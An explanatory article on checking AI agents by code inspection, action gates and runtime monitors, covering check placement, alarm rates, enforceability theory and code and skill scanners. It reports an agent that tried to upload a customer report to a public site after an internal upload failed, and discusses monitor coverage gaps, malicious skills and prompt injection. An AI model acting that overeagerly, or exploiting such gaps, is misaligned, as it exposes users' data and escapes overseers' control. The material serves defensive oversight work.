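# Static inspection and runtime monitoring in the oversight of AI agents

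## What can be checked, and when

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software, over many steps. Developers use agents to write and repair code, run commands on a computer, search the web and operate outside services such as mail or cloud storage. These actions have real effects, some of them permanent, so the people who deploy agents usually add checks. Static inspection means judging code or a proposed action before it runs. Runtime monitoring means judging the run itself, during it or soon after, from its record or its effects on the system. Which of the two can catch a mistake depends mostly on when evidence of the mistake appears, and that depends on how an agent works.

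### From instruction to effect

The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, turns that text into actions and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to do something, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

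One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Bolin also points out that the agent's main product is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, not its closing message. An overseer who reads only the closing messages therefore misses most of what there is to judge.

An agent's action can be checked in advance because the model's request is only text until the harness carries it out, and the harness can reject it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that in the software behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a rejection doesn't end the run. The model receives the rejection as the result of its call, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

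In an invented example, a company's nightly export is a script that pulls the day's customer orders from a database, writes them into a report and uploads the report to an internal file server. The script has failed three nights in a row. An engineer gives an agent a shell (a command line on the machine) and network access, and asks it to repair the nightly export.

1. The agent reads the script and its log, and finds that someone has renamed a column in the database.
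2. It edits the script to use the new name.
3. It runs the script. The report comes out correctly, but the internal server refuses the upload.
4. It tries the upload again, with the same result.
5. It proposes a shell command that would upload the report to a public file-sharing site, where the engineer could download it.

Step 5 is an overeager action, meaning one that the agent takes to help with the task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. The agent is still trying to deliver the report, and nobody has tampered with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a very similar case inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

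### Where a check can sit

Code inspection is the earliest check. A person or a program examines a script, an add-on or a configuration file as text or structure, without running it, and can do so as soon as the file exists. In the export case, inspection might show that the script sends customer data to whatever address a settings file contains, or that the agent's edit at step 2 changed more than a column name. It could not show the upload at step 5, because no file contains that command. The agent composed it only after the internal server had rejected the report twice.

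Code inspection also can't happen only once, before the session starts. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) argues that established ideas from programming-language research can be adapted to agents, but that three of the assumptions behind them don't carry over cleanly. One is that the system being analyzed is fixed before it runs. An agent can change its later behavior during a run by revising its memory, plans, instructions and generated code. Each piece of code therefore has to be inspected separately before it runs, including code the agent has just written. The repaired export script, for example, is new code at step 2 and can be read before step 3.

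The next check is an action check, which allows or blocks a single proposed action just before it would run. At step 5, the full command is available, including the file name and the destination, and nothing has left the company yet. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* lists the events at which a developer can attach such a check to an agent. Code that runs before a tool call can block or rewrite the call. Other events fire when the result comes back, when the agent stops and, in one version of the toolkit, when the session ends.

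Runtime monitoring uses those later events. It assesses the trajectory (the ordered record of the run, with its instructions, visible reasoning, actions and results) or the traces that the run leaves on the system. Some faults appear only when several actions are considered together. Barke and Murali give the example of a shopping agent that makes several purchases, each valid on its own, that together exceed the user's budget. In the export case, a monitor could connect three facts that mean little separately: the agent has handled customer orders, it has twice failed to deliver them, and it is now contacting an address that appears nowhere earlier in the run.

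A check can prevent an action only if it is blocking, meaning that the agent waits for the verdict. This is the default in Anthropic's toolkit. An asynchronous check runs while the agent carries on, so according to the documentation it cannot block or modify the operation, "since the agent has already moved on". It can still write to a log or notify someone, who may then stop the run before the next action.

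After the run, the record is complete, and a reviewer can compare every changed file with what the engineer asked for. The reviewer's options for fixing a problem depend heavily on the kind of action. Version control can restore the old export script in seconds, but a report posted on a public site cannot be reliably recalled because strangers may have copied it.

### The mixed case

Static inspection thus has two forms, code inspection and the action check. The action check counts as static inspection because it judges an action that has not yet run, but it may use the history of the run, which is the kind of evidence a runtime monitor uses.

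Barke and Murali divide static from dynamic analysis differently. Static analysis covers what exists before the agent starts: its prompts, tool descriptions, policies and workflow. Anything that depends on the trace so far is dynamic analysis, even if the verdict comes before the action. Their worked example shows why one might prefer this division. A shop's agent looks up order 4821, checks the return policy and then requests a refund of 127. The order number and amount are valid, but the monitor blocks the request because the shop must receive the item before giving a refund, and the record of the run shows that the customer has not shipped it. The agent then changes its plan and asks for confirmation of the return. The identical request could have gone through if the item had already arrived, so the verdict depended on the run's history, even though the monitor gave it before any money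 moved.

The input to an action check matters more than the label we give it, because two checks with the same rule can receive very different material. A filter that receives only the text of the command at step 5 can compare the destination with a list of approved addresses, which may be enough. But it cannot determine whether the engineer had agreed to publish the report, because it does not receive the conversation. The automatic check described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls along with the proposed action, so that it can compare the action with what the user authorised. Anyone assessing an action check should find out what input it receives before asking for its error rates.

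The layers also differ in how strong a guarantee they can offer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, reports that static methods can offer guarantees before deployment, but only for finite workflows specified in advance. It rates runtime monitoring as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, with guarantees that extend one or a few steps ahead. The export agent has no finite, predefined workflow. It chose step 5 based on what happened at steps 3 and 4, so an advance guarantee could cover the script or the tool settings but hardly the repair as a whole.

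### Origins in computer security

Both layers are much older than AI agents. Compilers and other program analysers have long read source code for errors without executing it. A founding text on runtime monitoring is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, which was worried about users with different clearances sharing one machine. Anderson judged that operating systems of 100,000 instructions or more were too large for anyone to validate by reading, let alone in all their possible behaviour when running. Anderson therefore proposed a reference monitor, which compares every access a running program makes to data, programs or devices with what its user is allowed to do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test. The last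 condition means that people can inspect the monitor itself before using it, so the two approaches relied on each other from the start. Searching records for signs of misuse came slightly later. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces that field to another report by Anderson, on spotting impostors by their unusual hours, volumes or patterns of use.

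"Always invoked" is the condition that agents strain most, since a check can judge only the actions that cross the point where it sits. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, count 15 routes by which a model's decision can reach its effect, and compare the places where a check can stand:

- A gateway is a relay between the harness and outside tool services. A check there reads the full content of the requests that pass through it, and nothing else.
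- Inside the harness, a check gets the tool's name, its arguments and the session around it.
- In the kernel, the core of the operating system, a check gets file paths and network addresses for nearly everything the agent's processes do. It gets no indication of which tool or session an event belongs to, and it picks up unrelated programs too.

According to Toyoda and colleagues, a check in the harness covers five of the 15 routes and one in the kernel can cover 13. These counts reflect what each position allows more than what existing products do. The test runs exercised only four of the routes, and the kernel product in those runs covered less than its position would allow. For the upload at step 5, a harness check would have access to the whole command and could also have the engineer's request. A kernel check would have access to a process opening a connection to an unfamiliar address,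 with no request to compare it to. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining the two positions, which seems right because the kernel check can cover more routes but has less information about what the user wanted.

### Misses, false alarms and rarity

A check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags. Making a check stricter usually lowers its miss rate but raises its false-alarm rate.

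The share of alarms that are correct depends on how rare harmful actions are, as well as on the check's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested a check running on its Sonnet 4.6 model and measured a miss rate of 17% on 52 overeager actions and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Its August 2026 tests, on other samples, gave lower miss rates. Suppose a check with the earlier rates reviews 10,000 proposed actions, of which 10 are harmful. It would stop about 8 of the harmful actions (83%) and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones (0.4%), so only about one in six stopped actions would be harmful.

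In general, if *h* is the share of all actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of stopped actions that are harmful = *h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*].

With the same two error rates, only the rarity of harm changes in this table, and all the counts are illustrative.

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Share of stops that are harmful |
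|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 40 | 2% |
| 10 | about 8 | about 40 | 17% |
| 100 | about 83 | about 40 | 68% |

The formula also shows which improvements would raise the share most. In the middle row, eliminating misses would raise it from 17% to only 20%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 29%. But eliminating misses would also stop the one or two harmful actions that now get through, and if one of them is the upload of the customer report, that may matter far more than the quality of the alarms.

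Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, with less favorable numbers. In the paper's hypothetical example, a site produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from real intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only about two-thirds of its alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of one in 1,000. Axelsson expected that if few alarms were real, the security officer would learn to ignore them all, even with time to investigate each one.

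That conclusion applies only partly to agents. Axelsson's alarms all went to a person, but when an action check blocks a harmless action, the refusal usually goes back to the model. According to Anthropic, this typically results in a single retry. Forty mistaken stops in 10,000 actions are easily tolerable in that case, but much less so if each one pages an engineer at night. The same false-alarm rate can therefore be fine for a blocking check and too high for a monitor that alerts staff.

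Even a low error rate per action adds up over a long run. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions and the check errs independently on each at 0.4%, the chance of at least one mistaken stop is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Independence is a simplification, because the actions in one run resemble each other. A check that wrongly blocks the export script once will probably block it again on the next try.

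## Deciding which layer a rule belongs to

A check can err because it is badly built, or because its rule cannot be decided from the information available to it. The text of a program does not always show what the program will do, and the record of a run does not show what comes next. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which rules each kind of check can enforce. Most of that work concerns ordinary programs, but it applies to agents with a few adjustments, and it can save a team from tuning a check that could never work.

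### What program text can settle

Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no code inspector can correctly determine, for every program and rule, whether the program could ever break the rule. The obstacle is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops.

Suppose an analyser could always determine whether a program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the analyser to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When the programmer runs D on its own text, the analyser's answer about D is wrong either way, so no such analyser can exist.

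A security team may want to know whether a program will upload a customer report, but no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. If we add a last line that uploads the report to any program that uploads nothing, the new program uploads the report exactly when the original finishes. A perfect upload detector would therefore also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this limit to every question about what programs compute whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

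Questions about a program's form, or about a limited number of its steps, can still have exact answers. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) defines static analysis as a procedure that accepts or rejects any program in finite time before it runs, so static analysis can enforce exactly the rules that an algorithm can decide. An algorithm can decide whether a program stops within 100 steps, because the program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time and the analyser can simulate it on every input of that length. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Even a decidable rule may take too much computation to check this way. With only two possible symbols, the analyser would have 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to simulate, or about 10³⁰.

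Static analysers over-approximate. They check every run that might occur, along with some that cannot, and accept a program only if none of those runs breaks the rule. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of an analyser that enforces the rule "eventually stops" by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps. It rejects every program that runs forever, but also every program that stops after more than 100 steps.

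The nightly export script from the earlier example could also trigger a false alarm. Suppose the script is allowed to upload only to the internal server and reads the server's address from a settings file. An analyser that receives only the script has to assume that the file could contain any address, so it rejects the script even if the file contains the right one. Better tuning won't remove this false alarm, but the team can remove it by giving the analyser the settings file too or by writing the address into the script. Many everyday code scanners instead report nothing when the evidence is unclear, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations.

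### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce some rules that an analyser can't always decide, because it doesn't have to predict the whole run. Hamlen and colleagues consider a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer. No analyser can decide for every program whether it will follow this rule, but a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program when it is about to write there.

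In principle, a monitor can enforce everything that static analysis can, because it could run the same analysis as soon as the program loads. Hamlen and colleagues still see good reasons to prefer static analysis where it works, because it doesn't slow the program down and it finds problems before any work has begun. A monitor may find a problem late and leave someone with a half-finished job to roll back. The comparison also assumes that both receive the same information, which often isn't true for agents, as the difference between harness and kernel checks shows.

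*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that observes a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up within a finite stretch of events and cannot be undone by anything that follows. Formally, let *P* be the set of runs that a rule permits. *P* is a safety property if every run *x* outside *P* has a finite opening stretch *x*₁…*x*ₙ such that no run beginning with that stretch is in *P*.

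Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it permits everything, and moves to "file read" at the first read. From then on it permits everything except sending. Schneider warns that the hard part is recognising every way a program can send a message, since there may be many, some of them obscure. For an agent with a shell, the monitor would have to recognise a great many.

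Some rules are not safety properties because they depend on more than one run. Whether a secret influences a message depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run can't show that. Monitors described as preventing leaks enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a secret. This ban also blocks harmless messages, so it is a kind of over-approximation at run time.

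Other rules depend on the future. The rule "Nobody waits forever for the printer" is never broken at any particular moment, because the printer might still become free. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, but a monitor can't always enforce it. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a limit on the number of execution steps by halting the program, but it can't enforce a limit in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

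Hamlen and colleagues later found that Schneider's conditions still admitted rules that no monitor can enforce. In their example, a program declares that it has finished with a resource, and a service then hands the resource to another program. If the first program uses it again, a monitor can detect the violation, but by then both programs have access and the service can't take it back from either. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to predict the later use at the time of the declaration. Similarly, evidence of a violation helps an agent's overseer prevent harm only if it arrives while somebody can still act on it.

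### Holding actions back and changing what runs

Halting the program is a crude response. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, study monitors that can also suppress single actions, insert actions, or do both, in which case they are called edit automata. They require any monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the behaviour of runs that already obey the rule.

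If edit automata may hold actions back, they can enforce any rule on finite runs that an algorithm can check on a completed run. The monitor suppresses all actions until the run so far is valid, then releases the ones it has held. In one example, a customer at a market must pay for every apple taken, and the monitor keeps partial sales from being visible outside the system. If the customer pays first, the monitor holds the payment until the customer takes the apples, then releases both actions together. If the customer takes apples and doesn't pay straight away, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

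A monitor loses this power when it has to let each valid action through before it examines the next. If the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all the monitors that Ligatti and colleagues study then enforce exactly the safety properties, whatever their other abilities. They say this stricter setting often suits interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they can continue. Agents mostly work this way, so a monitor can't quietly hold back a database query while the agent carries on.

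Whether a monitor can hold back an action depends on the action. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by what a monitor can do with them. It can both block and insert some actions, such as opening a file. It can insert a delay but not remove one. It can block an email but can't write one on the program's behalf, and there are some events it can only observe. They also quote a caution from later work by Ligatti and colleagues that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait to see how the program handles the reply, and then decide that the email was never sent. A monitor can hold an email in an outbox for an hour only if the agent's next step doesn't depend on the reply.

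A monitor can also enforce more rules when something else guarantees part of a program's behavior. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must close all its open files before it exits. A monitor that can only halt programs can't enforce this in general. But if another tool has already inserted closing commands at every exit, the monitor can safely let the program open files. A harness could provide a similar guarantee for an agent by withdrawing temporary passwords at the end of each session, whatever the agent does.

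Rewriting a program before it runs can enforce some rules that neither static analysis nor a monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder containing a file whose existence must stay secret. To obey the rule, a program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. Static analysis and monitoring can't enforce this because both would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. A rewriter can change the program so that every listing of the folder omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so nobody has to work out which programs would have broken the rule. Hamlen and colleagues also prove that some rules cannot be enforced by any rewriter.

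Nobody can rewrite an agent's future decisions in this way, but a team can often change what the agent receives. If the agent repairing the export doesn't need real customer names, the harness can give it a copy of the data without them. Removing the names is usually better than trying to detect whether they influenced something the agent wrote.

### A gate before irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that send email, move money and take other irreversible actions. Ray models an action check mathematically as a gate. For each proposed action, the gate receives the action, the history of actions that have taken effect, and answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains personal data. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another.

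According to Ray's main theorem, a sound and transparent gate can enforce a rule that some run could satisfy if and only if the rule is a safety property and an algorithm can determine, from the history and the answers, whether the run so far is still good. For gates of a simpler design, with a finite set of states plus some stored values and counters, a machine of that design must be able to determine this.

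One half of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the state of the run and refuses exactly those actions that would make the run break the rule. The other half shows that a transparent gate can't enforce a rule that isn't a safety property. Some endless run breaks such a rule even though every finite beginning of it could still have continued into a permitted run. A transparent gate must therefore allow the next action at every step, and so it allows the whole forbidden run.

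Ray's example of a rule that no such gate can enforce is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must decide at once. If it blocks the payment, it disrupts runs in which the confirmation would have followed, and if it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come and the money is gone. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but this is impossible when payments are immediate and final. Substituting a different action doesn't make more rules enforceable. Ray makes no claim about passing the decision to a fallible person.

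A team that wants this rule has to change either the rule or the payment system. It could require confirmation before each payment, which is a safety property that needs only one remembered fact per payment. Or it could queue payments, which restores the ability to hold them back. Banning every other action until the agent confirms doesn't guarantee a confirmation, because the agent might just stop. Schneider noticed the same gap in a rule for online sellers, where a monitor can keep a paid seller from doing anything except delivering but can't make the seller deliver.

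Ray acknowledges adapting much of this from the older results. The theorem also assumes that the answers to the yes-or-no questions are correct, and it leaves out how an agent reacts to a refusal, although refusals sometimes changed what the agent did next in Ray's experiments. It establishes whether a perfect gate could exist for a rule, but not how well a real one performs.

### Three rules for an email and payment assistant

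Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user under three rules. Each rule forbids something definite within a single run, but checking them requires very different information.

**No personal data to unapproved recipients.** Before a message is sent, the gate needs the recipient's address, the list of approved addresses and the full text of the message. Comparing the address with the list is exact. Whether the text contains personal data depends on its meaning, so Ray leaves that decision to a judge, typically a language model, which can miss personal data or flag harmless text. It makes sense to compare the address first, because the judge's mistakes then affect only messages to unapproved recipients. A team that can't accept any misses could block all email to those recipients, which removes the need for a judge but also stops harmless messages.

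To enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, the gate needs the recipient, the proposed amount, the date, and the total already sent to that recipient that day. If the total is *s*, the proposed amount *v* and the cap *c*, the gate allows the transfer when *s* + *v* ≤ *c*. With an illustrative cap of 500 and earlier transfers of 300 and 150, it allows a transfer of 50 but blocks one of 100. The check requires no judgement of meaning, but its inputs have to be trustworthy. Ray requires the date to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that could supply its own date could reset the total at will. The total also has to cover every agent that can pay from the account, because two agents with separate totals could each spend the full cap.

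To enforce the rule "send nothing after the user revokes access", the gate needs to store only whether the user has revoked access. This is Schneider's two-state monitor with a different trigger. Timing and coverage are harder than the logic. The revocation must reach the gate before it approves or blocks the next message, and the gate must cover every route by which the assistant can send, not only the mail tool.

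Code inspection happens too early to replace the gate for any of these rules, but it can check parts of the setup in advance, such as whether every sending tool in the configuration goes through the gate.

### Analysing the rules themselves

A set of rules can also be inspected before use, at least to check whether each rule can ever take effect. For example, a rule against transfers that are both below 10 and above 500 will never block anything, and whoever wrote it may not notice.

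Ray proves that if the rule language is too rich, no tool can always determine whether a rule can ever take effect. Two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero are enough to make it too rich. A machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, so an author could write a rule that runs an arbitrary program one instruction at a time and takes effect when the program stops. Determining whether that rule can ever take effect would mean solving the halting problem. The gate can still enforce the rule step by step.

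The rules teams commonly need are simpler. Ray identifies a restricted language in which a tool can always answer the question, using memory that grows only moderately with the length of the rules, though the search may take a long time. Counters in this language only go up, and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Each recipient or other key has its own counters, and the parts of a rule set don't depend on one another.

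Two simplifications make the analysis possible. Once a total passes its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so with whole-number amounts and a cap of 500, the tool needs to consider only the values 0 to 500 and "over". If any recipient's total can exceed the cap, a run with a single recipient can show it, so the tool can ignore the others. The language covers the daily cap, the ban on sending after revocation, and rules that require a login before access. The daily cap needs no reset at midnight because each recipient has a separate counter for each day.

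Small additions can take a rule outside the language. This happens if refunds reduce the daily total, because the counter can then go down, or if the assistant may never send more money abroad than at home, because the rule then compares two counters. Such rules may still be analysable in particular cases, but Ray's guarantee no longer covers them. A team could keep the daily cap within the language by counting payments and ignoring refunds, which makes the cap slightly stricter.

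### Sorting a set of rules

Many rules in ordinary language combine several demands, so it helps to split them first. For software in general, Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, describes dividing a large requirement into smaller ones, enforcing at run time those that permit it, and verifying the others beforehand. Each part should then name a specific event that must not happen. If a part instead requires something to happen eventually, the team should turn it into a precondition, as with payment and confirmation, or have the harness perform the action itself. The team can then use four questions to decide which layer each part belongs to.

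1. *Can the text settle it?* If the code or configuration contains everything the rule depends on, inspect it before the run. If inspection works only by over-approximating, try it on a sample of good programs to see how many it rejects. Rules that depend on what the agent will choose to do need a later check.
2. *Does it need the history?* If not, an action check can decide from the proposed action and a fixed list. If it does, write down exactly what the check must remember, such as a flag or a running total, and where that information comes from. Keep it where the agent can't change it.
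3. *Does it need a judgement of meaning?* Separate the exact part from the part that needs judgement, and apply the exact part first. Only the remainder needs a judge, and only there do the judge's error rates matter.
4. *Can someone undo the effect?* If not, the check must be a blocking one. If the effect is easy to reverse, an asynchronous monitor or a review after the run may be enough. Where possible, make the action reversible, for instance by saving a draft instead of sending.

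The answers can conflict. If a rule needs judgement and guards an irreversible action, it requires a blocking check that will sometimes be wrong, so a stricter, exact rule may be better. The table applies the questions to invented rules for the agent that repairs the nightly export.

| Rule | What settles the matter | Place |
|---|---|---|
| The script must not contain the database password | The text of the script | Code inspection, repeated after each edit |
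| Uploads may go only to the internal server | The destination in the proposed command; nobody can recall a public upload | Blocking action check with a list of addresses |
| No more than three upload attempts a night | A count of earlier attempts | Blocking action check that keeps a counter |
| Edits must stay within the requested repair | A comparison of the edits with the engineer's request; version control can restore the old script | Review after the run, before the script goes back into service |
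| The engineer must receive a list of all changes | No single action can break this rule | The harness sends the list when the session ends |

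## Inspecting code, add-ons and settings before they run

Code inspection suits rules that can be checked by reading the code, such as the ban on a database password in the nightly export script. Suppose the agent has just repaired that script. It now contains the new column name, a password that someone typed in years ago, a query for the day's orders, and an upload command that reads its destination from a settings file at run time. An inspector can find the password in several ways but can't determine the destination from the script alone.

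Studies of inspection usually report precision and recall. Recall is the share of bad items that the inspector flags, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. Precision falls as bad items become rarer, so precision measured on a sample where half the items are malicious is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

The studies also differ in what they count as bad. Some look for vulnerabilities, meaning mistakes an attacker could later exploit, and others look for code written to do harm. Neither category covers a script written in good faith that sends data somewhere its owner wouldn't want, which is the worry in the export case. Vulnerabilities are common enough in agents' code to justify looking for them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test of five coding agents with five language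 models on 105 tasks in C and C++. The best combination produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time.

### Pattern rules

The simplest inspection tools search the text for patterns listed in advance. A rule for hard-coded secrets might look for a variable called "password" followed by a value in quotation marks, and it would find the password in the export script. This kind of search establishes only whether the listed patterns are present.

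Meta's *CodeShield* describes a scanner of this kind. Meta first released it with its Llama 3 model and later built it into LlamaFirewall, its 2025 set of open-source guardrails for agents. The scanner covers eight programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness. Its first tier takes under 100 milliseconds and passes anything suspicious to a more thorough second tier, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's production systems, the first tier handled about 90% of inputs without the second, typically in less than 70 milliseconds, which is fast enough to scan every script an agent writes.

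CodeShield's measured accuracy depends on the test. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% on a labelled set of insecure code. *STELP* (2026), which proposes a rival system, retested CodeShield on a benchmark of harmless and malicious programs, where CodeShield blocked 68% of the malicious samples and allowed 93% of the harmless ones.

Other results are worse. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested Semgrep, a pattern-matching tool that CodeShield also uses, on applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications. On a second benchmark, its recall was 80% to 93.8%, but the benchmark's makers had chosen tasks whose solutions such tools tend to flag. Semgrep's flags were barely better than chance at identifying insecure code.

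*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compared static analysis with working exploits on 28,984 pieces of generated code that functioned as intended. Measured against the exploits, static analysis had a precision of 87% and a recall of 60%. It missed flaws such as an off-by-one bounds check. It also flagged 27% of the code that resisted the exploit, though some of that code may have had flaws the exploit didn't trigger. Relying on static analysis alone would have favoured methods whose code merely contained defensive patterns. A team that has its agent revise code until the scanner reports no flaws also risks getting code that contains such patterns but can still be exploited.

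### Parsing the code and permitting only listed constructs

Programmers can write the same operation in many ways, which makes text searches unreliable. A parser converts the code into a syntax tree, in which each import, function call, loop and value is a separate node. An inspector can then examine the operations regardless of spacing or variable names. It can also reject by default any construct that is not on a list of permitted ones.

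KodeAgent's *Code Security* documents such an inspector for agents that write Python:

1. It parses the code and rejects anything that isn't valid Python.
2. It compares the imports with a list of approved modules. The default list covers text and data handling, with nothing for networks or operating-system commands.
3. It searches the tree for risky operations and adds up their scores. A critical one, such as running a piece of text as code, blocks the program immediately. Lesser ones block it when the total exceeds 15.
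4. A language model reviews the code against written guidelines, and the code then runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what it can reach.

The documentation puts the added delay at about 100 to 200 milliseconds and warns that these features are not bulletproof.

A permitted list can give an exact guarantee only about a program's form, namely that it contains nothing outside the list. *STELP*, which takes this approach, blocked every malicious sample and allowed 98.1% of the harmless ones on the benchmark where it retested CodeShield. But that benchmark builds on short programming exercises, which rarely need a network or a database, so even a narrow list blocks few harmless programs. The export script needs both. Once the team has approved a database library and an upload library, passing the check shows that the script uses nothing else, but not where it sends the data.

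### Tracing data from secrets to outputs

Data-flow tracing checks whether sensitive data can reach an exit, which lists of constructs don't cover. The inspector takes the parsed code, a list of sources (where sensitive data enters) and a list of sinks (where data can leave). It marks each value that comes from a source, carries the mark through every assignment and function call, and reports any path that ends at a sink.

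In the export script, the trace follows order data from the query to a variable, then into the report and on to the upload command. This finding is correct but not yet useful, because the script is meant to send orders somewhere. Whether the flow is acceptable depends on the address in the settings file. Tracing the database password might reveal more. If it also reached the upload command, that would be a clear fault, whatever the destination.

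If the tracer over-approximates the possible data flows, a clean result proves that no path exists between the listed sources and sinks, at least for the language features that the tool models. Fast scanners usually don't provide this proof because they check only for typical chains, such as reading a credential, encoding it and sending it over the network.

A team can also write data-flow rules for the agent itself before it starts. Barke and Murali list several, including a ban on external messages that derive from confidential sources and a ban on using untrusted data in a tool call without validating it. But an agent that chooses its steps one at a time has no complete data flow to inspect in advance, so the harness has to track each value's origin during the run.

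Alternatively, an agent can write a whole program first and let it act on the agent's behalf once it passes verification. The program's data flows are then written out in its code before anything runs. This approach is less flexible, because a program written beforehand would have needed instructions for handling the refused upload or would have had to stop there.

### Proving that a program obeys a policy

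A program verifier takes code and a formal statement of what the code must do, and tries to prove that the code does it for every permitted input. This is too demanding for most code that agents write, so *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies a small guard program that decides whether each of the agent's actions may run.

The user states a rule in ordinary language and describes the agent. A language model writes the guard and, separately, a set of formal constraints. A further step looks for ambiguities in the rule and asks the user to resolve them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. The system then generates tests and revises the guard until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts. Finally, a verifier for Python called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

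{*C*ₚᵣₑ} *p* {*C*ₚₒₛₜ},

which means that if the conditions *C*ₚᵣₑ hold when the guard *p* starts, *p* will finish and the conditions *C*ₚₒₛₜ will then hold. If the proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample or an error trace, and the model uses it to revise the guard or the constraints.

For the daily cap on transfers, the condition to prove could be that the guard never allows a transfer that takes the day's total over the cap. A proof would cover every possible amount, including those that tests don't try.

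The proof does not cover two steps. A language model wrote the constraints, so the verifier may have proved the wrong rule. At run time, a language model also extracts the guard's inputs from the agent's data, and a correct guard will give a wrong verdict if it receives the wrong recipient or amount. Where the inputs come from a structured tool call, ordinary code could copy them instead, which would eliminate these extraction errors.

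How many tasks an agent completes under a guard depends partly on what happens after a violation. Miculicich and colleagues tried four responses: ending the whole task, blocking the one action, stopping the tool without returning a result, and telling the agent which rule it broke so it can replan. If the guard is mistaken, the first response ends a legitimate task, while the last gives the agent a chance to finish it. Comparisons of guards should therefore count completed tasks as well as blocked attacks, since a guard that refused every action would block every attack.

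A verifier could also examine the export script. It might prove that the script uploads only to the internal server as long as the settings file contains that server's address. Someone would still have to check the settings file each night.

### A language model as the reader

A language model can assess code together with its comments and stated purpose. It might flag that an export script has no reason to contact a file-sharing site, which a check against any list of constructs would miss. It can also explain its verdict to a person. But the verdict is not proof, and another model, or the same model on another day, may reach a different one.

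A model reader is most useful where the text is not all code, as with skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Skills usually run with all the privileges of the user who installed them. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Of the 632 faults they labelled, 84.2% were in the main instruction file and 8.5% in scripts, so a scanner that reads only the scripts would miss most of them.

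### How well skill scanners work

In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) combined several static techniques in one scanner, including pattern rules, data-flow tracing and a comparison of each skill's declared abilities with its code. Their August 2026 test used 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they had made by inserting attacks into real skills. The scanner flagged 62% of the malicious skills. It caught 93% of the 28 that stole data, 42% of the 12 that used prompt injection (planted text that redirects the agent from the user's task) and none of the 11 that destroyed files. Deleting a folder looks the same in an attack as in an honest cleanup script, except for which folder is deleted and why.

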